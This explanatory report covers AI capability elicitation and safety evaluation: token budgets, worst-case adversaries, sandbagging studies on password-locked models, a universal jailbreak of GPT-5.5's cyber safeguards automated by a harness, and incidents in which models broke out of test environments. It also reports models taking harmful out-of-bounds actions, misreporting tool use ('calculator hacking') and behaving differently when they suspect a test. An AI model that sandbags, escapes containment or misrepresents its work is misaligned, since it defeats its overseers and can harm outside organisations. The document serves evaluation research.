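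AISI scores its simulated network attacks by the average number of steps completed. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, which is therefore probably a relative increase in steps, such as from 10 to 16 of the 32 in The Last Ones, and not a 59-point rise in the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI notes that performance was still rising at that budget, so this result doesn't show where the limit is.

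Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, raised token limits well above the usual levels on five other benchmarks. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
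| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the usual limits were already high. But on HealthBench, models hardly improved even with over 600 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

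A higher token limit doesn't always help an agent that keeps running out of tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but raising the limit substantially would have improved its success rate very little. The agent may have been stuck, in which case it would have used any extra tokens the same way.

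Agents may also stop before using their full budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two agents through long research projects, and both spent less than half of their API budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. By METR's definitions, this is a spurious failure, because a harness that tells the agent to continue might fix it. An evaluator who doubled that agent's budget would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

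The score also depends on how the agent spends its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten short runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but three of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long run. An evaluator who tries only one of these methods may get a score well below the best one achievable with the same token budget.

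### When to stop looking

A best-found score is only a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget, or if the evaluators know of a promising improvement that they haven't tried. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise by comparing the score y at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The result g is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the trend continued. They treat a g below 1 point as weak remaining growth. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, although the table shows an average gain of only 1.3 points. The budget limit there had risen by a factor of only 1.4, so a gain of 1.3 points corresponds to about 9 points for a tenfold increase.

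That rate can determine whether a model is judged to be below a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model scores 42% at the highest budget tested and gains 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget (g = 9). If the trend continues, the model will reach the threshold at 10^(8/9), or about 8 times the tested budget. If a run now costs $10, an attacker would need to spend about $80 on one. The evaluator can't responsibly report that this model is below the threshold without either testing the larger budget or explaining why no attacker would pay for it. Extrapolating the curve is a poor substitute for the test, because AISI still considers predicting high-budget results from cheaper runs an open problem.

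A flat curve is better evidence, but only about the harness that produced it. On three of their benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback ended because the software stopped the model after it kept repeating essentially the same answer. The curve might have risen again with a harness that made the model try something new.

Statistical stopping rules make it more efficient to measure a chosen configuration, but they don't help find a better one. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It collects more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, since one rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. In AISI's trials, the tool cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. However, if the harness is bad, even 1,000 runs will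 underestimate what the model can do, although the estimate will be very precise.

A stronger rule would combine these checks with METR's procedure. Before testing, the evaluators would name the attacker they have in mind and set a budget at least as large as that attacker's. They would fix every spurious failure, including agents that quit early. They would keep trying to improve the configuration until g fell below 1 point and several new ideas in a row had failed to raise the development score by more than chance. Then they would score the best configuration once on the test set and give a second team a fixed period to beat it. The gap between METR's 0.51 and Anthropic's 0.21 suggests that the second team is the most important step to keep.

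If the second team can't do significantly better, the score is a reasonable estimate of what people with similar skill, access and money could achieve now. It doesn't cover an attacker with better methods than either team, or harnesses that people build after the test, which is one reason developers add safety margins.

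## What counts as the worst case, and can testing reach it?

The worst case depends on who the adversary is and what they can change, so even a score that a second team cannot beat may be above or below it. The invented model from the first section has a different worst case for each kind of adversary.

### Who can change what

An ordinary user can write prompts and choose product options, such as an agent mode or a higher effort setting, while the safeguards stay on. This user can reach configurations A to D, so the worst case is at least 45%.

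A skilled user can also build a custom harness, pay for a larger budget and look for ways around the safeguards. If they find a reliable way past the refusals, they might get above configuration E's 58% and close to the helpful-only variant's 66% without access to the weights.

Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model and run it without the filters and monitors on the developer's servers. That person could be a thief, an insider, or anyone if the developer has published the weights. For them, 66% may understate what the model can do, because training on the dangerous tasks might add ability that the helpful-only variant lacks. An insider may also have the developer's training software and unreleased checkpoints, which a thief might lack.

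Testing can also miss the worst case because a model may do worse on a test than it would in real use. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate, but flawed training can produce much the same result by accident. For example, the invented model might score 45% in configuration D when evaluators test it, but complete 60% of the same tasks for a real user. Testing more configurations might not correct the error, because every score on the list could be too low.

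### Standing in for the adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or building a harness around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model might do if inputs in real use bring out dangerous behaviour that the test did not. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both, including prompting, harness design and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

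For either purpose, evaluators test a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as what they can't test. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. If the contractors outnumber the likely attackers, are more skilled and have the same access to the model, the attackers probably can't do better than the contractors. Without that comparison, the contractors' best score is only another lower bound.

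The argument fails when methods keep improving. Someone who downloads a model today may use it in two years with harnesses and training techniques that don't exist yet. Redwood doubts that any developer could build a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community. It suggests forecasting improvements and retesting as methods advance. Retesting works well for a model on the developer's servers, because the developer can add protections or withdraw the model if the score rises. Once the weights are public, a later test may reveal a danger, but nobody can recall the copies.

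OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took the attacker's role, using the company's own training methods.

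### What retraining removes

OpenAI tested two kinds of retraining on gpt-oss. The first, anti-refusal training, rewards a model for complying with harmful requests and produces a helpful-only variant. It reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and largely preserved its general ability. The second, task-specific fine-tuning, trains the model to do well in the dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI combined both kinds with practice using a web browser.

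The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while human experts scored about 20%. After retraining, it scored higher than the experts. But the retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill.

In cybersecurity, retraining helped very little. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges raised scores on professional-level challenges by an amount within the margin of error. Without hints, every version scored zero on the simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which training on security tasks did not fix.

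A helpful-only variant is therefore the right tool when a model openly refuses to do something it can do. It won't add missing skills, and it may not help when a model appears to try but fails on purpose. Task-specific fine-tuning can help with both, but then it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from ability the model already had or from something it has just learned. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the released model can already do, but little for a worst case that includes an attacker with the weights, who could teach the model the same things.

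### Models trained to hide what they can do

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models, the kind METR suggested for checking its procedure. The researchers measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover that ability without it. They also made a tougher version using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent.

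On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the tougher models. Combining techniques helped, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* still described fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

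Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, ran a similar comparison on eleven password-locked models of their own. They measured the share of the hidden ability that each method recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% with the password, a method that raises the locked score to 80% has recovered 87.5% of the gap. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%, depending on the model. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model beat the unlocked one. Adding random noise to the models recovered at most 3%.

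Le and colleagues also partly overturned the verdict on steering. Earlier steering added to an internal signal to push it in the right direction, while their method sets the signal to the value it has when the model is performing honestly. In one model they studied closely, accuracy barely moved until the signal was about 60% of the way from its locked value to its unlocked value, then rose sharply, so a smaller push would have seemed ineffective. The new method recovered 94% to 101% across the eleven models. On three of the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

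The 2025 study correctly reported that the steering it tried had failed, but the conclusion that steering could not work would have proved wrong within about eighteen months. Any worst-case claim based on a list of failed techniques could prove wrong in the same way.

Fine-tuning can fail too. When Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%, although the password still brought out nearly the full ability. These were not the models from the 2025 study, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it means a low score after fine-tuning cannot prove that an ability is absent.

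Detecting whether a model has hidden capabilities may be harder than recovering them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a team from AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without retraining any of the models. It classified one of the five correctly, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain, it classified two correctly.

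Prompting misled the detecting team because some harmless models improved more than a sandbagging one did. Anti-refusal training recovered no hidden ability, although it had worked in some earlier studies. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task from the test in question brought both sandbagging models up to at least their full ability. Training on different tasks didn't help with the model that underperformed on only one test.

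Such training can also overshoot. That model gained about 35 percentage points on its weak test after fine-tuning, but only 13 when given the password. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues still favour retraining over detection, since evaluators who want a safe upper estimate don't need to know why a score was low.

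These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it would be with a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might detect the retraining and perform well only while it lasts. For open-ended work such as research, there may also be no correct solution to train on.

There is little sign so far that leading models sandbag when it would serve them. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or cause it to lose abilities. The model still scored 99.6% or more on each version of the test. But in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, so it may have answered honestly because it thought its honesty was being tested.

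### Safeguards off and safeguards under attack

When outsiders can use a product only through the developer's servers, a worst-case claim about it depends on whether the model has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards keep people from using it. Evaluators should test these separately. To measure the ability, they should turn off everything that might block the model. To measure the protection, they should leave the safeguards as customers will encounter them and attack them as hard as the stated adversary could.

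Neither result can replace the other. If the invented model scores 66% with safeguards off, it has the ability, but the score doesn't show whether a customer can use it. If an attack on the safeguards elicits nothing dangerous, either the safeguards held or the model lacked the ability. If someone steals the weights, even a perfect result for the filters on the developer's servers no longer matters.

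How much protection safeguards offer depends on whether an attacker has to defeat them again for each request. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task 66% of the time when nothing blocks it, and an attacker's requests get past the safeguards 5% of the time. Each attempt then has a 0.05 × 0.66, or 3.3%, chance of success. If attempts are independent, 20 of them give a 49% chance of at least one success, although a developer who notices the repeated attacks may close the account long before that. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests, succeeds on about 66% of attempts.

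AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, they then used Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout long tasks. A test that sent one hostile prompt at a time would have missed how much the harness strengthened the attack. The harness therefore matters as much when testing safeguards as when testing ability, and a claim that safeguards resist experts needs evidence from attackers who can build such a harness.

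### Does an unlimited adversary make every model dangerous?

If testers assumed an adversary with unlimited money and skill, every model would have the same worst case, because that adversary could make almost any model dangerous or train a better one instead. The result would be useless for deciding what protections a particular model needs. OpenAI warns of a milder version of this mistake, in which testers give a simulated attacker too large a budget and overstate how likely or severe an attack would be.

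Evaluators usually define the worst case by stating the adversary's skill, access and budget before testing. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot train a comparable model from scratch, which limits the question to what the published weights add. They also compared the retrained model with what attackers could already get. It scored below OpenAI's earlier o3 model on nearly every test, and on most biology tests another open model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues note that this kind of comparison has a weakness, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

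A budget also has to fit the kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level security challenges. That many attempts may be feasible when searching privately for software flaws, but probably not when attacking a live network. The worst case read from the same score curve is therefore higher for the software search than for the live attack, and evaluators can report both.

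Evaluators who state an adversary can still choose a convenient one. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR pointed out that the stated adversary excluded anyone with more resources. A biology company might retrain the model at great expense for its own research and publish the result, which an attacker with almost no money could then download. For open weights, the relevant budget may therefore be the largest that anyone will spend on improving a model they then share, which is much harder to estimate than what one criminal can afford.

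Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their harnesses were simple and their training data limited. Their result is good evidence about an attacker who works much as they did, but weaker evidence about one with a much better harness, even if that attacker has less money. A result obtained on a stated budget is an upper bound on what attackers with that budget could do only if the evaluators standing in for them spend it at least as well.

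### When the test itself does damage

Turning safeguards off can also make a test dangerous to people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during practice exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

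The models ran without the filters and monitoring that normally block cyber misuse, because Anthropic wanted to measure their underlying ability. They still had their safety training, unlike helpful-only variants. Anthropic later concluded that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed, and it also found a fourth, from January 2026. The incidents involved only seven runs in all, while the original review alone covered about 141,000. But evaluators run these tests so often that even a very low rate can produce real victims.

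Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September because the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's restraint to contain a test.

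These incidents are a strong argument for better containment but a weak one for leaving the safeguards on in every test. A developer that never measures the model's underlying ability won't know how much damage a jailbreak or theft of the model could do. Evaluators can also turn off the safeguards that would hide this ability while keeping those that contain the model during the test. For example, a monitor that stops the model only when it leaves the permitted network doesn't lower the model's score on tasks inside that network.

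Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. By default, testers must use a hardened environment without internet access and check it before every evaluation. They must confirm that each challenge is solvable, since an agent given an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere. They must also tell the model what it may not do, rather than only describe its environment, and run a monitor that can end the test.

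In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Isolation can also lower the score, because some real attacks need the internet. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Evaluators who want a realistic worst case will sometimes have to accept either more risk or a less complete result.

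Evaluators face that choice less often when they specify the adversary. They don't need to disable the safeguards to test a claim about ordinary users. If a model already exceeds the level of concern in a contained test with its standard harness, they also don't need to build a more dangerous version just to get a higher score.

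## Can results be reported for the whole range of real deployments?

An attacker can pick whichever configuration works best. Other people use a model in many configurations, which they choose for convenience or don't choose at all. The deployment distribution includes all these configurations, each weighted by how much it is used.

### From a list of configurations to a distribution

The evaluator first lists the configurations in use and estimates each one's share of use, for example from a developer's logs. The evaluator then runs a sample of tasks in each configuration and calculates the mean score, weighted by those shares. Quantiles show how widely scores vary around that mean. The 95th percentile is the lowest score with at least 95% of use at or below it. The evaluator can also report the share of use in configurations that score beyond a chosen limit, and the configuration with the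 worst score, along with that score.

The table applies this to configurations A to E of the invented model from the first section. The last column covers the case where the custom harness becomes popular, so that E grows from 1% to 10% of use while the consumer app shrinks from 70% to 61%.

| Summary | E has 1% of use | E has 10% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| Median score | 12% | 12% |
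| 95th percentile | 34% | 58% |
| Share of use above the 50% threshold | 1% | 10% |
| Worst cell | 58% | 58% |

Ten times as much use now happens above the threshold, but the mean rises by only 4.1 points because only 9% of use moved, from a configuration that scores 12% to one that scores 58% (0.09 × (58 − 12) = 4.1). The worst cell doesn't change. A developer that tracked only the mean and the worst cell could easily miss the increase in use above the threshold.

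The mean is a good summary when every failure does about the same harm. If a chatbot gives wrong train times, the number of misled passengers depends on the average error rate, whichever configurations they used. The mean works poorly when a few configurations cause most of the harm. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) suggests calculating an expected loss by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it does and adding up the results. If each success in configuration E did 100 times as much harm as a success anywhere else, E would account for 78% of the expected loss with 1% of the use. However, nobody has a good estimate of how much harm each outcome would do for dangerous capabilities.

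The shares also depend on whether the evaluator counts sessions or tokens. Suppose the example gives shares of sessions, and a session in C, D or E uses 20, 40 or 200 times as many tokens, respectively, as one in A or B. E then has 1% of the sessions but 31% of the tokens. Sessions are probably the better unit for harms that happen once per conversation, and tokens for harms that become more likely the longer an agent works. Readers can't tell what the shares measure unless the report states the unit.

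### Six models in three harnesses

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports results for a large grid of such cells, but without usage shares. It tested February 2026 versions of six models from six companies on four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench measures whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

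Each model answered the questions directly and in three harnesses. In the ReAct harness, the model reasons and can call simple tools in a loop. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In the map-reduce harness, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored runs.

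The table shows, in percentage points, how much each harness changed the share of safe answers compared with direct access. The benchmark rows include only questions that a model answered both ways.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
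| All four, pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The pooled effects of ReAct and the critic are both within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance as too small to matter. But the critic's −0.8 averages a substantial loss on bias questions (BBQ) with gains elsewhere. Someone who deploys a model to screen job applications would care much more about the BBQ loss than about the average.

Map-reduce lowered the pooled rate from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of this loss may have occurred because the harness split multiple-choice questions into parts and almost never passed the answer options to the calls that worked on those parts. When Gringras put the options back in a smaller test on BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none.

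Another version of map-reduce, from the software library LangChain, includes the original question in every call. On 50 bias questions with the same model, the score fell 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to complicate estimates of usage shares. A survey could show that 10% of customers use map-reduce without showing which of these losses applies to them.

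The format of the questions mattered too. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2 points. Software read off the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps don't show that the models behave more safely when the options are missing. Still, users rarely ask multiple-choice questions, and the gaps make it harder to describe real deployments from multiple-choice results.

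The sycophancy test is the clearest example of how an average can hide large changes in individual models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across the five models with sycophancy results barely changed, so it would not alert a company deploying Opus in this harness to the drop.

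The study covers everyday safety problems but not dangerous capabilities, so it can't show how much these harnesses would change a score on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The harnesses are also simple, and the ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt. Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the test software, which may therefore suit Opus better than its competitors. Leaving Opus out reduces the pooled map-reduce loss to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus. Scoring is a more serious worry, because an earlier version of the paper detected refusals by matching keywords, and that method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

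The pooled figures also weight each benchmark by its number of questions, which is unrelated to how people use the models. If 5% of a product's traffic went through this map-reduce harness and the rest went directly to the model, the product's mean safety rate would fall by less than 0.4 points, but the customers behind that 5% would still experience the full drop in safety.

### Why the harness explains only 0.5% of the variance

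Gringras calculated that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in the results and the choice of harness explains 0.5%. The harness figure is small mostly because Gringras measured single answers, so it doesn't show that harnesses hardly matter.

A harness can cause one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions than direct access, even when the choice of configuration explains less than half a percent of the variance in safety. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and about 73.7% are safe overall, so the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or 0.194. The safe rates for direct access and the three harnesses (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of only about 0.00086 around their mean. This is 0.44% of the variance of a single answer, close to the figure that Gringras got from a fuller statistical model.

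The figure is also an average over models and benchmarks on which the harnesses had opposite effects. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across configurations.

The benchmark accounts for more of the variation in results than the harness does because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what they count as safe. With direct access, for example, models gave safe answers to 90.8% of the BBQ questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. The 33-fold difference between the benchmark's share and the harness's therefore doesn't measure how much attention a company should give to each.

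A developer might still hope to average over all the benchmarks and harnesses and publish a single safety score for each model. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be with a generalizability coefficient:

G = V(models) / [V(models) + V(error)]

V(models) is the variance of the models' true average scores. V(error) is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and harnesses in the test. If G were 1, the models would keep the same relative positions with any similar selection of benchmarks and harnesses. If G were 0, the differences between their scores would depend entirely on the selection.

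Gringras estimated G at 0.251. V(models) was about 0.00069, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Together, these values imply an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the differences between models that the score was supposed to measure.

The 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, largely because the calculation used only five models, so these data can't show whether a combined score would be useless or very good. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and Gringras projects about 0.51 for a study with eight harnesses and twelve benchmarks. The proposed alternative is a scorecard that publishes the safety rate in every cell and has no overall score. The opposite shifts of Opus and Llama 4 are a stronger argument for this than the reliability estimate, because even a reliable average would hide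 them.

### Averaging over prompts

Prompts are the easiest part of a configuration to sample, because an evaluator can write ten of them in an afternoon. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, runs each task with several prompts and records the lowest, highest and average results. One prompt template had the lowest result on an admissions test and the highest on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so no single template was best for every task.

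A single prompt can make a model's score misleadingly high or low. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with the scores the same models got from many other prompts. On several tasks, the published scores of the BGE models were near the bottom of the range. On one task, the published score of a Qwen3 model was near the top. Comparing these published scores would give the Qwen3 model an advantage that came from the choice of prompt.

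Choosing the best prompt doesn't solve this, because the top-ranked prompt often changes. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts repeatedly under varying conditions, using up to 200 examples each time. Even with 200 examples, the most frequent winner typically came first in no more than 60% of the repetitions. Averaging over prompts avoids the need to choose one.

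*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models with five versions of each prompt and reported accuracy along with the gap between the best and worst versions. It left one version out of the gap because the results on one benchmark reflected a problem with the evaluation software rather than the models' sensitivity to wording. A wide gap can therefore come from faults in the test as well as from the model.

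All of these studies use prompts that researchers chose, and a plain average treats each prompt as equally common. The studies show how much a score depends on wording, but an evaluator needs prompts from real users to find out how often a model misbehaves in practice.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random samples of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release. After release, they measured the real rates in the same way. They analysed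 about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Among problems whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

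The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even the developer, which had the real conversations and the real model, had trouble reproducing its own default configuration.

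Replayed conversations also look much less like tests, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test has fewer clues that it is in one. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. Other measures of test awareness were also close to their real-world levels in the simulation.

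However, the sample has large gaps. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all API and Codex traffic. In the invented example, they would have sampled configuration A and missed B to E, which include every configuration where the model works as an agent.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When a checking model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of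 the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but few outside evaluators could get data like these.

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Forecasts this accurate can reveal large problems in a chatbot, but they can't reliably rank two models that perform similarly.

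### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model can do well on a representative sample and still fail many times in deployment, because so many people use it. Suppose a model runs 3,000 times without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs this is 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million runs without a failure.

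The limit is much weaker for rare configurations. If the 3,000 runs follow the usage shares in the invented example, only 30 of them are in configuration E. Even if none of those 30 runs fails, the failure rate in E could still be almost 10%.

Testing each prompt several times helps with fairly common failures. For one small model, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and recommended at least three runs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. But an estimate can also settle at zero because the failure is too rare to have appeared. Even after 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate on a prompt could be as high as about 6%.

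Another approach, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is to predict the rare failures from near misses. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a request that it nearly always refuses may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. The evaluator can estimate it even if no dangerous answer appears, for example by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous sentence.

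The forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of requests. Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of behaviour, the highest scores rise by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in requests. The researchers fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

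Suppose that in a test with 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. These probabilities have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, so a tenfold increase in requests adds about 0.29 to the highest score. Two more tenfold increases give a score of −1.36 for the worst request in 100,000, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The model could therefore pass all 1,000 tests and still face a request after release that elicits the behavior about once in 50 tries.

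Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error for safety, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

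They also applied the method directly to configurations. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. From a small sample of the prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any prompt in a much larger set would produce. The average error was 5 percentage points overall and 14 points on the harder questions, where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Such forecasts are useful because developers can't try every system prompt their customers will write.

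The method has only been tested on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, while popular models handle billions of requests. It relies on ten scores, so an unusual sample can skew the line. Most importantly, it assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

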